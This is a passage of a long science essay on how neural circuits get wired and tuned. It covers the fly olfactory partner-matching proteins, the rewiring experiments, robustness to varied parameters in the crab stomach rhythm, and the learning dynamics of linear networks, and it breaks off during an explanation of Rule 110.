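Most proteins known to guide a neuron's final choice of partner work by attraction. The best-known examples in the antennal lobe are two teneurins, Ten-m and Ten-a, which each bind to copies of themselves on other cells. They cannot explain how the neurons of two neighbouring glomeruli, VA1d and VA1v, choose different partners, because both groups have a lot of Ten-m and little Ten-a.

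Li, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Repulsions instruct synaptic partner matching in an olfactory circuit*, looked for proteins that keep these two pairs apart. They compared gene activity in the developing neurons and chose 36 candidate genes. Reducing the activity of 14 of them sent some axons to the wrong glomerulus. They then focused on three sets of proteins: Toll2 with Ptp10D, Fili with Kek1, and Hbs or Sns with Kirre. In each set, a smell neuron with a lot of one protein tends to have a proper partner with little of the other. Proteins that repel each other should show this pattern, since partners have to stay together.

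VA1d axons carry Ptp10D, and VA1v dendrites carry Toll2. Some of the axons entered VA1v when the team removed either Ptp10D from the axons or Toll2 from the dendrites. The two proteins could still have been acting separately, so the team next put extra Toll2 on the VA1d axons, whose partner dendrites carry Ptp10D. Those dendrites drew back from the axons, and some grew into another glomerulus. Also reducing Ptp10D in the dendrites largely prevented this, so the effect of Toll2 on one cell depends on Ptp10D in the other.

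Li and colleagues could not detect direct binding between Toll2 and Ptp10D, or between Fili and Kek1. A third molecule may link each pair, or the test conditions may have been wrong. Hbs and Sns do bind Kirre, but related proteins attract each other in the worm *C. elegans* and in the mouse's smell system, so binding alone does not show whether an axon will stay or leave. Researchers assigned the proteins their roles in the code by watching where axons and dendrites go, so part of what biologists call a molecular code is a list of observed behaviours.

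The same three repulsive signals can help wire many glomeruli. Most types of projection neuron have high levels of only one or two of them, so they can repel some of the wrong axons and still connect with the right ones.

### Five changes and a new partner

In *Rewiring an olfactory circuit by altering cell-surface combinatorial code*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) used these results to move the axons of DA1 smell neurons to the projection neurons of VA1v. They considered ten proteins, four that attract and six that form repulsive pairs, and changed them only in the DA1 smell neurons.

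They first tried eight changes one at a time. Six had slight effects of the intended kind or close to it, but none came near a full switch. They then tried combinations and settled on five changes.

| Protein in DA1 smell neurons | Change | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Kek1 | More | The old partner has Fili, so the axons should now avoid it |
| Fili | More | The old partner has Kek1, which should also drive the two apart |
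| Ptp10D | Less | Toll2 on the new partner should no longer repel the axons |
| Ten-a | Less | The old partner has Ten-a, so the axons should stick to it less |
| Connectin (Con) | Less | The old partner has Con too |

With all five changes, nearly all the DA1 axons left their old partners and overlapped with the dendrites of the new ones. Omitting any one of the five made the switch less complete. This result is based on overlap in microscope images, not a count of synapses. Even in normal flies the overlap is always below 100%, partly because both kinds of neuron also connect with other cells. The VA1v smell neurons, which the team had not altered, kept part of the VA1v dendrites, so the projection neurons there now had two sets of inputs. Two other types of smell neuron that the team checked stayed in their usual places.

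To test whether the new connections worked, the team measured the activity of the VA1v projection neurons while blowing odours at the fly. In normal flies, the pheromone palmitoleic acid activates these neurons, and the male pheromone cVA, which DA1 smell neurons detect, inhibits them. In the rewired flies, both pheromones activated them. Changes in other neurons of the lobe could have contributed, but the responses to three other odours were much the same as in normal flies.

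The pathway through the DA1 glomerulus normally stops males from courting other males, while the one through VA1v encourages courtship. Lyu and colleagues put one normal and one rewired male in a small chamber for 25 minutes and counted how often each extended a wing, which is how a male fly sings to a mate. The rewired males did this significantly more often than the normal males. They courted virgin females, which have no cVA, about as much as normal males did. When five rewired males shared a chamber, they sometimes formed a chain in which each courted the one in front.

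The courtship result alone would not prove a new connection, because males whose DA1 neurons are silent also court other males. Lyu and colleagues therefore compared rewired males whose DA1 neurons were silenced with rewired males whose DA1 neurons they could switch on with red light. With the light off, both groups courted more than normal males. The red light seems to discourage courtship in general, but with it on, the males with active DA1 neurons still courted more than normal males and the silenced group did not. So losing the old connection and gaining the new one both seem to matter.

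The team then tried the same approach on VA1d smell neurons and sent them to three different partners in separate experiments.

| New partner of VA1d smell neurons | Proteins changed | Axons that switched |
|---|---|---|
| VA1v | 4 | More than half |
| DC3 | 5 | More than half |
| DL3 | 2 | Almost all |

The axons that did not switch stayed with their old partners. All three new partners responded more strongly to odours that VA1d neurons detect, although the response in DL3 was small. A single success could have come from trying many combinations until one worked, but redirecting one type of neuron to three places is much harder to explain that way, even though two of the switches were only partial.

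### What a rule about attraction would have predicted

At the level of rules, one might say that an axon branch stays where attraction exceeds repulsion and otherwise withdraws. Someone who knew only this rule could have correctly predicted that more repulsion from the old partner would loosen the connection, that several changes would usually have a larger effect than one, and that a neuron could switch partners without any change to the partner itself.

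But the rule does not predict where the axons will go. When Lyu and colleagues raised only Ten-m in DA1 neurons, most of the axons left their old partner, consistent with the rule, but none overlapped with VA1v. An earlier study had found that such axons tend to go to DL3, perhaps because the proteins there suit them better. Predicting the destination requires knowing which proteins each candidate partner carries. For example, VA1d lies between DA1 and VA1v, and its dendrites have a lot of Fili, so the extra Kek1 on the rewired axons should have kept them from stopping there on the way.

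The rule also needs rewording. We can use the expression data in the two *Nature* papers to count the known attractive and repulsive interactions before and after the five changes.

| Axon and candidate partner | Attractive | Repulsive |
|---|---|---|
| Normal DA1 axon, DA1 dendrites | 3 | 0 |
| Normal DA1 axon, VA1v dendrites | 0 | 1 |
| Rewired DA1 axon, DA1 dendrites | 1 | 2 |
| Rewired DA1 axon, VA1v dendrites | 0 | 0 |

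The rewired axons have no known attraction to their new partner. Collins (2025), in *How to rewire a fruit fly brain*, a Stanford news article, describes the third part of the strategy as increasing attraction between the new partners, but none of the five changes added an attractive protein. If the rule "stay where attraction exceeds repulsion" is taken literally, the axons should not stay anywhere. Either some attractive protein is missing from the list, which is quite possible because dozens of surface proteins differ between types of smell neuron, or an axon stays where the balance of attraction and repulsion is best, even if repulsion is stronger. In the second case, where an axon stays depends on which partners are within reach.

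The count treats every interaction as equally strong, which is surely wrong. Adding a third repulsive protein, Kirre, worked no better than adding just Kek1 and Fili, although by the count three should work better. The scores are also rough. Lyu and colleagues scored a protein as high or low by whether its RNA level was above or below the midpoint of the range, then corrected some scores using protein measurements and genetic experiments. Some of the agreement between the code and the wiring may come from these corrections. One of the two papers describes Fili as high on the DA1 dendrites, while the other describes it as mostly absent there.

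The researchers could use the code to decide which way to change each protein, but they had to find the best set by experiment. The rule could not have given them this guidance, because the information about which cells connect with each other lies in how the proteins are distributed across the cells.

Lyu and colleagues write that the choice of proteins seems flexible as long as partners share attractive proteins and lack repulsive pairs, while cells that should not connect do have repulsive pairs. The proteins in their experiments belong to several families. This is a rule-level account of a molecular code, and a case of multiple realizability within a single brain, since different proteins keep different pairs of neurons together or apart. The account must still include a table of which cell carries which protein, whereas an account of self-avoidance needs no such table because a neuron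 can draw its surface proteins at random.

### An axon can only choose what it meets

Someone who prefers growth rules can reply that the code worked only because other processes had already narrowed the choice of partners. Lyu and colleagues picked DA1 and VA1v partly because the axons of their smell neurons take similar paths. For two of the three VA1d experiments, they also lowered Sema-2b to move the axons closer to their intended partners. Fewer axons switched without this step, so the effect of the matching proteins depended on the axon's route.

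Outside researchers made much the same point in The Transmitter's *How developing neurons simplify their search for a synaptic mate* (2025). Claude Desplan, a neurobiologist at New York University, said that there are too many cells and too few surface proteins for tags to be the only strategy. Hiesinger compared wiring to dating, where "you can only date someone you meet", and both sides have to be mature and have enough time together. Although he is a leading advocate of developmental rules, he praised the rewiring as the first work to show that a combination of changes to surface proteins can "predictably rewire" a circuit.

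The reply is right about the path, but the explanation still needs the molecules, because Sema-2b and the Toll proteins help set that path. A biologist who wants to change it has to know about them too. One can state the rule "follow your type's arc" without naming these proteins, just as one can describe the growth of axons in the fly's eye by their speed and angle. But an axon in the eye has little left to choose once it reaches the right place, while a smell axon on the correct arc still passes several types of dendrite.

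The experiment also leaves the blueprint problem open, because the researchers used genetic tools to put the proteins on the right cells, and a developing fly has to do this on its own. But it suggests that the fly's task may be easier than it looks, since the axons still switched even though Lyu and colleagues had little control over the exact amount or timing of each protein.

Hiesinger told The Transmitter that the work does not address "the moment of choice". The proteins might only bring axons close to certain dendrites, after which each axon forms synapses with whatever is nearby, or they might also help form the synapses. Julie Lefebvre, of the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, guessed that misdirected axons would probably not form synapses with the wrong target. But Li and colleagues found evidence suggesting that they do. Misplaced axons were rich in a protein that marks the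 sending side of a synapse, and the rewired projection neurons responded to their new inputs. Neither result shows what the surface proteins do once an axon and a dendrite have touched.

### Netrin and composite instructions

Biologists have often divided the molecules that wire the brain into instructive ones, which determine where an axon grows, and permissive ones, which just let it grow. In his essay on composite instructions, Hiesinger argues that the two differ in degree. A molecule contributes to an instruction only when other molecules and conditions are in place, and the instruction consists of the whole combination.

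His main example is netrin, a protein that textbooks present as a signal attracting axons from a distance. Biologists discovered it by looking for something that could direct axon growth in a dish. In the spinal cord, many axons grow towards the midline, where cells at the floor of the cord make netrin. This growth goes seriously wrong in animals that have no netrin at all or lack its receptor, DCC. Netrin at the midline therefore seemed to be drawing the axons in.

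The original experiment removed netrin everywhere at once, so it could not distinguish a signal at the destination from support along the way. More than 20 years passed before anyone removed netrin only from the target, which had little effect. Removing it along the path made the axons go astray, so they seem to need netrin where they are growing, much as they would need a growth factor, a standard example of a permissive molecule. Netrin is as important as before, but the direction of growth must come partly from whatever places it along the correct path.

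The effect of each contribution to a composite instruction depends on the others. Netrin and DCC are useless without each other. An attractive signal turns a slow growth cone more sharply than a fast one, but has no effect on one that has stopped. Hiesinger also describes mice that lack three related surface proteins, cadherins 6, 9 and 10. These mice have a specific wiring fault in the retina, but the groups of motor neurons in their spinal cord sort normally.

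The rewired flies fit this idea well. Five changes that each did little alone moved nearly all the axons when combined, and each protein's effect depended on what the other cell carried. But Hiesinger also suggested that an instruction might consist entirely of many small contributions, none of which stands out. That does not seem to be the case here, since two to five proteins out of dozens were enough to redirect most of the axons.

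A weakness of the idea is that almost any result fits it if every molecule counts as context for every other. Hiesinger admits that nobody knows the relative contribution of any component in the netrin example. Lyu and colleagues took a step towards measuring such contributions by leaving out one change at a time, but each result holds only for a cell that has the other four changes.

Luo told Collins that the rewiring was a milestone "in one part of one circuit" and that the next question was whether it generalises. *‘Push-pull’ recipe for neural wiring used in multiple brain regions* (Barker, 2026) describes three later mouse studies in which researchers found the same pair of surface proteins at work in many regions, including the visual and auditory systems and the spinal cord. One of the pair, TEN3, is a teneurin like the fly's Ten-m. It attracts axons and dendrites that also carry TEN3,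 while its interaction with the other protein, LPHN2, repels them. Regions that never come into contact can reuse the pair without confusion. According to Luo, how much attraction and repulsion each matter depends on which of the two a growing axon meets first. An axon that has to cross the wrong region relies more on repulsion to keep it moving.

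## The crab's stomach rhythm: one output from many settings

Surface proteins can bring the right neurons together, but a working circuit also needs synapses of suitable strength and neurons that fire readily enough. These settings depend partly on ion channels, proteins that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane. The conductance of a membrane or a synapse measures how easily current flows through it. Crabs and lobsters are useful for studying how exact these settings must be, because a core of only nine to twelve neurons drives one of their stomach rhythms.

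These neurons belong to the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells that controls the stomach muscles. The faster of its two rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, has three phases. The two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons first fire a burst of electrical pulses, or spikes. The lateral pyloric (LP) neuron fires next, followed by five to eight pyloric (PY) neurons. The anterior burster (AB) neuron has a direct electrical link to the PD neurons, and together they set the pace.

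All the main chemical synapses in this circuit inhibit the receiving cell. AB and PD burst without an outside trigger, and each burst silences LP and PY. When the inhibition ends, LP and PY rebound and fire. LP recovers first, partly because more of the inhibition PY receives is slow-acting. The agent here is a neuron, and the rule for LP and PY is roughly to burst once the inhibition stops.

One can also describe the result by order and timing alone. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) give the timing for 99 lobsters, whose cycles lasted 1.5 seconds on average. The ranges in brackets extend two standard deviations either side of the mean.

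| Neurons | Start of burst, as a share of the cycle | Share of the cycle spent firing |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 0% | 39% (31–46%) |
| LP | 53% (43–64%) | 26% (15–38%) |
| PY | 76% (64–88%) | 35% (24–46%) |

This description leaves out the length of the cycle, which varies a lot. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* (Kushinsky, Morozova and Marder, 2019) reports rates from 0.2 to 1.6 cycles per second in 49 living crabs. *Animal-to-animal variability in motor pattern production in adults and during growth* (2005) reports that in adult lobsters the phases (the points in the cycle at which neurons start and stop firing) varied much less than the length of the cycle and did not depend on it.

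### Twenty million model networks

To find out how precisely a circuit must be set to produce this pattern, Prinz and colleagues simulated a network of three cells. One stood for AB and PD together, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons. They used five versions of the first cell, five of the second and six of the third, each with its own mix of eight membrane conductances. Seven synapses connected the cells, with strengths from zero to 100 nanosiemens (nS, a unit of conductance). Four synapses could take five different strengths, and the three onto PY could take six. The number of possible networks was therefore

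5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

and the team simulated all of them, which took several months.

Prinz and colleagues first applied a loose test, which required all three cells to burst regularly in the right order, with a pause between the end of the AB/PD burst and the start of the LP burst. About 20% of the networks (4,047,375) passed. For the strict test, 15 measures of the rhythm, including those in the table, had to fall within the range for the 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 networks, or 2.2% of the total.

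The networks that passed had very different settings. Two of them produced almost the same rhythm, even though every conductance the team compared differed at least threefold. For six of the seven synapses, every strength from zero to 100 nS appeared in some successful network. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1% of the successful networks, and it is also weak in real animals.

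The strict test still allowed a lot of variation, because the LP burst could start anywhere between 43% and 64% of the way through the cycle. Prinz and colleagues therefore chose a fast, a medium and a slow network and looked for others that differed from each by less than 10% on all 15 measures. They found 534, 633 and 207 such networks, and within each group most synapses still covered the full range of strengths. This is a modest kind of multiple realizability, because the networks were built from the same kinds of channels and synapses in different amounts.

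All 150 combinations of cells could also produce an acceptable rhythm with suitable synapses. This is less surprising given that the team had chosen the cells, from a library of almost 1.7 million models, for their resemblance to real neurons isolated from the circuit. Even so, sodium conductance varied fourfold among the five pacemaker cells, and one potassium conductance varied fivefold.

Each setting can vary widely, but only some combinations work. Almost 98% of the networks failed the strict test, and changing the cells while keeping every synapse the same could leave one cell silent or reverse the order of LP and PY. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) started from 100 networks with similar rhythms and different settings. These networks tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their cells' membranes.

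The wide variation also appears outside the 2004 model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) used more abstract model neurons and required similar timing from every circuit. Seven of the 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

### Variation in real animals

Only measurements can show that animals do reach the same rhythm with different settings, because a simulation shows only that they could. In *Models wagging the dog* (archived 2023), Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to reply critically to Prinz and colleagues, and questioned whether real circuits are built with such different parameters.

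Some of the variation is certainly real. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) measured three potassium conductances in the same identifiable neuron, the inferior cardiac neuron, in 22 crab preparations. The highest value was 2.9 to 4.0 times the lowest, depending on the conductance.

This is comparable to the differences between the model cells, but much smaller than the range of synapse strengths in the model. Prinz and colleagues also did not simulate the inferior cardiac neuron. A conductance could vary simply because it has little effect on the neuron, so these measurements do not show that a high value of one conductance makes up for a low value of another.

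### Averaging neurons that work

When conductances vary between neurons, a model built from the average of many cells can fail to behave like a typical one. Golowasch and colleagues made 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances and found 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. They then built a neuron with the average conductances of those 164, and it fired three spikes per burst.

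The failure depends mainly on two of the conductances. A cell fires only once per burst unless it has enough sodium current to start a second spike and enough of a certain potassium current to reset the membrane after the first. As a rough rule, a cell fires more than once if its sodium conductance is above 100 and its potassium conductance is above 25 (in millisiemens per square centimetre). This rule ignores the other three conductances, but it fits all six models for which Golowasch and colleagues list values.

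| Model neuron | Sodium | Potassium | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of A and B | 225 | 60 | More than 1, by the rough rule |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

Neuron A has too little potassium conductance for a second spike, and B has too little sodium conductance. A neuron with their average conductances has enough of both. On a graph with one conductance on each axis, the one-spike neurons form an L, and the average falls in the empty space between its arms. Averaging could fail in the same way for a whole network if its working settings form a region of this shape.

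Golowasch and colleagues also tested 500 random neurons within about one standard deviation of the average, and only 28% fired one spike per burst. Looking at each conductance separately doesn't reveal the problem, because each one just tends to be low. An experimenter has to measure both in the same cell to see it. However, averaging often works. In the same simulation, averaging the neurons that fired two spikes gave a neuron that fired two, and the same was true for higher numbers.

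### Heating the circuit

Crabs of the species *Cancer borealis* live in water that can warm or cool by 10 °C in a day. Warming speeds up every process in a neuron, but by different amounts, which could disrupt the timing of the rhythm. In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern* (Tang, Goeritz and colleagues, 2010), researchers in Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University reported that the rhythm sped up between 7 and 23 °C but the phases remained almost constant.

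Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) then went beyond this range in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*. They kept 11 crabs at 7 °C, 9 at 11 °C and 12 at 19 °C for at least three weeks. They removed the nervous system that controls the stomach, placed it in a dish and warmed it from 7 to 31 °C in steps of 4 °C, holding each step for at least five minutes.

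Up to 23 °C, the groups were hard to tell apart. The rhythm sped up from 0.73 to 2.79 cycles per second in the cold-kept animals and from 0.63 to 3.03 in the warm-kept ones. The phases hardly changed in either group.

Above 23 °C, the rhythm broke down in many preparations, at different temperatures and in different ways. In some, PD and PY kept bursting while LP fell nearly silent. In others, PD and LP stopped and PY fired continuously, or a normal rhythm came and went. A few preparations still had a good rhythm at 31 °C. Animals kept in the cold generally did worse at high temperatures than those kept warm, although this difference had not shown up in their rhythms at lower temperatures.

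The team used data only from preparations that recovered at 11 °C, so heat damage was not the reason. One preparation was heated to 31 °C twice and broke down in much the same way both times. This suggests that the type of failure was a property of that circuit rather than chance, though a single example is weak evidence.

The usual measure of how strongly a process depends on temperature is its Q₁₀, the factor by which its rate increases when the temperature rises by 10 °C. Suppose that two opposing processes are in balance at 11 °C and have Q₁₀ values of 2 and 3. At temperature *T*, the ratio of their rates is

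(3/2)^((*T* − 11)/10)

This is about 1.6 at 23 °C and 2.25 at 31 °C. A circuit may tolerate the mismatch at 23 °C but not the one at 31 °C. Circuits with different conductances will tolerate different amounts of mismatch, and different parts of them will fail first.

Tang and colleagues interpreted the variety of failures as evidence that the crabs' circuits had different settings. They argued that circuits with nearly the same settings should break down in similar ways. This is plausible, but they did not measure the conductances of the circuits they heated.

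In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) used drugs to isolate the pacemaker neurons, AB and PD, from the rest of the circuit and warmed them to 31 °C. Above 23 °C, some of these pacemakers sped up, some slowed down and many stopped, apparently in two distinct ways. A mathematical model could stop in two ways similar to these, and its settings at 11 °C determined which one occurred. Models that behaved very similarly at 11 °C could behave very differently when hot.

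Crabs may have hidden differences besides their conductances. Haddad and Marder (2018), in *Circuit robustness to temperature perturbation is altered by neuromodulators*, showed that a circuit's heat tolerance also depends on neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons and synapses behave. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness of a crustacean motor circuit*, from a different laboratory, reports that the neurons' behaviour at high temperatures also varied dramatically between individuals in two other crab species, *Carcinus maenas* and *Hemigrapsus sanguineus*.

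Someone who knew only the order and phases of the rhythm could have predicted one crab's timing from another's anywhere between 7 and 23 °C. They could also have learned, without studying ion channels, that the rhythm tends to fail sooner in crabs kept in cold water. But they would have needed to know the mechanism to predict which neuron would drop out in a particular crab.

### Changing the acidity

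Acidity also affects many ion channels at once. In *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) exposed 15 stomach preparations to solutions between pH 5.5 (acidic) and pH 10.4 (alkaline), starting from a normal pH of 7.8. They changed the pH in steps of about 0.5, held each step for 15 minutes, and varied whether acid or alkali came first.

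The rhythm generally persisted from pH 6.1 to 8.8, a roughly 500-fold range in hydrogen ion concentration. At pH 10.4, some preparations kept a strong three-phase rhythm, while in others the rhythm became slow and weak.

At pH 5.5, however, 14 of the 15 stopped firing. Usually the bursts weakened first, then some neurons went silent, and finally all of them did. Strong acid therefore revealed much less variety than heat did. The rhythms also differed at normal pH, and preparations in which PD burst slowly at the start tended to stay slow at both extremes. Some of the differences under stress were thus already visible in the frequency, which a description by phases leaves out.

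Haley and colleagues ran the same test on 15 preparations of the cardiac ganglion, which drives the crab's heartbeat. Only six became less rhythmic at pH 5.5, but the cardiac preparations as a group were more sensitive to alkali than the stomach circuits. The two ganglia use almost the same set of ion channel genes, so a list of channels would not have predicted this difference. It probably depends on how each circuit uses them. The stomach rhythm relies on inhibition and rebound, while in the heart circuit the pacemaker cells excite the others.

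Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, warmed the stomach circuit from 11 °C in steps of 2 °C at normal, acidic and alkaline pH. The rhythm's frequency and phases differed little between the three conditions until it was close to breaking down, but it broke down at lower temperatures in acid and in alkali. The safe temperature range at normal pH therefore does not apply at other pH levels, where a rhythm that looks normal may be much closer to breaking down than it would be at normal pH.

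### From nerve to muscle

The stomach can stop working even when its nerves keep a steady rhythm. *Compensation of the effects of temperature on a motor system* (Jacquerie, DiMartino and colleagues, 2026 preprint) reports simultaneous recordings of nerve activity, muscle membrane voltage and muscle contraction. As the temperature rose, the nerves kept their rhythm, but contraction weakened and was the first to fail. The muscle could still contract when stimulated with a high concentration of potassium. Warming had shifted the voltage of its fibres farther from the level at which they contract.

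A potassium current may be one reason. Jacquerie, Poghosyan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature and pH-dependent potassium currents of muscles of the stomatogastric nervous system*, found a current in one stomach muscle that responds to both temperature and pH. Drugs that block the classical voltage-gated potassium channels had no effect on this current, and the muscles had active genes for two channels of another type that could carry it.

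In the contraction experiments, warm muscle contracted weakly when the team stimulated it at the slow rate typical of a cold crab, but a faster rate restored part of the contraction. The faster rhythm of a warm crab therefore helps keep its stomach moving, even though the phases of the rhythm are the same as in the cold.

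## What a training rule predicts about a learning network

Crabs can keep the same stomach rhythm with quite different conductances, which are set by a process that nobody designed. In an artificial network, a program written by a person sets the weights. Training usually starts from random weights and repeatedly applies one rule: change each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each weight is an agent, and the rule does not specify what any of them will end up doing. The programmer also chooses an objective (the quantity that training reduces) and an architecture (the layout of units and connections).

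Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that these choices are the part of a network that people can understand. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and they wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew felt able to use those weights to explain how it tells a cat from a dog. They suggested that brains may be similar, so neuroscientists should ask how a brain learns to work before asking how it works. Kording was also part of a larger group that proposed studying brains through objectives, learning rules and architectures.

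### Why the recipe is shorter than the result

Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on how far a description can be shortened before it stops working. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go players have long tried to reduce their game to a book of rules, without much success, because any short list leaves out a lot that matters. Lillicrap and Kording expect most trained networks to be more like Go. A network with knowledge of the world has to store facts such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no one could derive these facts from a principle. When researchers tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier to understand.

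The recipe is also more useful to an engineer than the trained weights, because the engineer can change it to train a network for a different task. With only the weights, the engineer can do little except repeat the original task.

But the recipe is short only because it leaves out the training data. The program contains a pointer to a million photographs, which supply most of the network's information. Lillicrap and Kording accept this and divide the explanation into compact principles and data that nobody can summarise. The simulation of the fly's eye also needed outside data, the heel positions and angles measured in real flies, but these fit in a small table.

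They also allowed that someone might one day find a readable description of a trained network. Six years later, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found a growing collection of results about what happens inside such networks, but little agreement on a framework for organizing them. Reading trained weights is therefore no longer as hopeless as it seemed in 2019. The training recipe may still be easier to understand, but that helps only if it lets someone predict what the network will learn.

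### Strong patterns first

One kind of network is simple enough for an exact prediction of how it learns. It has three layers of units joined by two layers of weights, and it is linear, meaning each unit outputs only a weighted sum of its inputs. Two weighted sums in a row amount to one, so a single layer of weights could compute anything this network can, but it would learn very differently.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli trained such a network to produce an item's properties when given its name (*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, 2018). In their smallest example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The two animals can move, and each item also has a property of its own, such as the canary's ability to fly. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks the correlations between items and properties into separate patterns, each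 with a strength *s*. Apart from a pattern that all four items share, the strongest one distinguishes animals from plants. Weaker ones distinguish the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree.

For each pattern, let *p* be the strength of the connections into the middle layer and *q* the strength of those out of it. The network's output then contains the pattern with strength *a* = *pq*, which should end up equal to *s*. Reducing the squared error in small steps gives

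τ d*p*/d*t* = *q*(*s* − *pq*) and τ d*q*/d*t* = *p*(*s* − *pq*)

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the size of the steps. Each layer changes in proportion to the remaining error and to the strength of the other layer, so when both are weak, both learn slowly. If *p* and *q* start equal, they stay equal. Then *a* = *p*², its rate of change is 2*p* d*p*/d*t*, and

τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

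Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had already solved this equation. Separating the variables and using 1/[*a*(*s* − *a*)] = (1/*s*)[1/*a* + 1/(*s* − *a*)], the time to get from a starting strength *a*₀ to *a* is

*t* = (τ/2*s*) ln[*a*(*s* − *a*₀) / (*a*₀(*s* − *a*))]

At half strength, *a* = *s*/2, so *a* and *s* − *a* cancel, which leaves

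*t*½ = (τ/2*s*) ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1)

The table gives the results for two patterns that both start at *a*₀ = 0.01. In the last row, the network has only one layer of weights and follows τ d*a*/d*t* = *s* − *a*.

| Time to reach | Strong pattern (*s* = 4) | Weak pattern (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of final strength | 0.47τ | 1.20τ |
| 50% | 0.75τ | 2.30τ |
| 90% | 1.02τ | 3.40τ |
| 50%, with one layer of weights | 0.69τ | 0.68τ |

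With two layers, the strong pattern is 90% complete before the weak one reaches 10%, whereas with one layer both reach half strength at almost the same time. If the weak pattern starts a hundred times smaller, at 0.0001, it takes twice as long to reach half strength (4.61τ), but its rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2τ. An observer would see no apparent change for a long time, then a fairly sudden rise.

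The equation therefore predicts that the network will learn to distinguish animals from plants before it distinguishes birds from fish. Psychologists have long argued that young children also learn broad categories before narrow ones. Less obviously, the equation also predicts that the network will temporarily make errors that appear in none of its training examples. When it has learned that a salmon is an animal, but not yet how fish differ from birds, its estimate that a salmon can fly rises. The estimate falls again once the network learns that difference, which is a weaker pattern. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones. They also proved that a network with one layer of weights never makes such errors.

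These predictions require knowing the strengths of the patterns in the data, but not looking at any trained weights. The learning rule therefore predicts the order of learning only for a particular set of examples.

### Where the equation stops working

The derivation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, that the steps are small, and that the connections for different patterns start out separate and balanced. Random starting weights do not meet the last condition, so the patterns compete for the same units at first. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that the equation was still a good approximation if the random weights were small. The middle layer also has to be large enough, because a network with only ten units there learns only the ten strongest patterns.

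Linearity is a more serious restriction. The 2013 paper also reports training a network whose middle units respond along an S-shaped curve, using 32 items with 1,000 properties each. The network learned the patterns at roughly the predicted times, but the paper warns that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

The prediction can fail badly for a nonlinear network. Suppose a network has to report whether exactly one of two switches is on. Over the four possible settings, neither switch alone is correlated with the answer, so the pattern has a strength of zero and the equation predicts that the network will never learn it. This is correct for a linear network, but a nonlinear network can learn the pattern because a unit's response to one switch can depend on the other.

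Nonlinear networks can also change in ways we would not expect from the remaining error. In the linear equation, learning stops when *a* reaches *s*. But *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes a researcher who forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday and found that the network, which had seemed only to memorise its examples, had abruptly begun to answer new ones correctly.

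Linear models are still useful guides in some of these cases. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, reports that for one family of methods, training choices that work well in linear models also work well in nonlinear ones. Some methods in this family do not reduce any single quantity as they learn, so they have a learning rule and an architecture but no objective in the usual sense.

### The same output from different weights

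Even in the linear network, the final behaviour does not determine the weights. The equations for *p* and *q* keep *p*² − *q*² constant throughout training, so any initial imbalance remains at the end. For the pattern with *s* = 4, if both strengths start at 0.1, they both finish at 2. If *p* starts at 8 and *q* at zero, they finish at about 8.02 and 0.50. Both products are 4, so the two networks, trained by the same rule on the same data, give the same output.

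The two networks would respond differently to damage, much as similar crab circuits fail in different ways when heated. An accidental increase of 0.1 in *q* raises the output by 5% in the balanced network and by 20% in the other. The half-strength formula also applies only to the balanced network, so the starting weights affect both the mechanism and the course of learning.

The middle units can also divide the work in infinitely many ways. One network might have a unit that responds only to the difference between animals and plants, while another spreads that difference over all its units. In the 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random weights and compared how similar the activations for any two items were within each network. When the starting weights were small, individual units differed between the networks, but the similarities were nearly identical.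 When the starting weights were large, the similarities differed too, although both networks had learned the same task. So with small starting weights, the training rule determines how similar the items' activations are to each other, but not what each unit responds to.

### Rules without a shortcut

The half-strength formula is a shortcut because it lets us calculate the network's state at a late time without working through the steps in between. The formula for the length of a body segment is also a shortcut. Hiesinger thinks that a growing brain has no such shortcut. His publisher, Princeton University Press, says his book argues that information must unfold in a process that takes time and energy, in artificial networks as well as biological ones.

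A cellular automaton called Rule 110 makes this easier to see. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either on (1) or off (0), that all update together. In Rule 110, a cell looks at itself and its two neighbours. It switches off if all three are on, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both off. Otherwise it switches on. This covers all eight possible cases, so eight bits are enough to write down the whole rule. Starting from a single cell that is on, the first seven rows are

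1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111, 110001, 1110011

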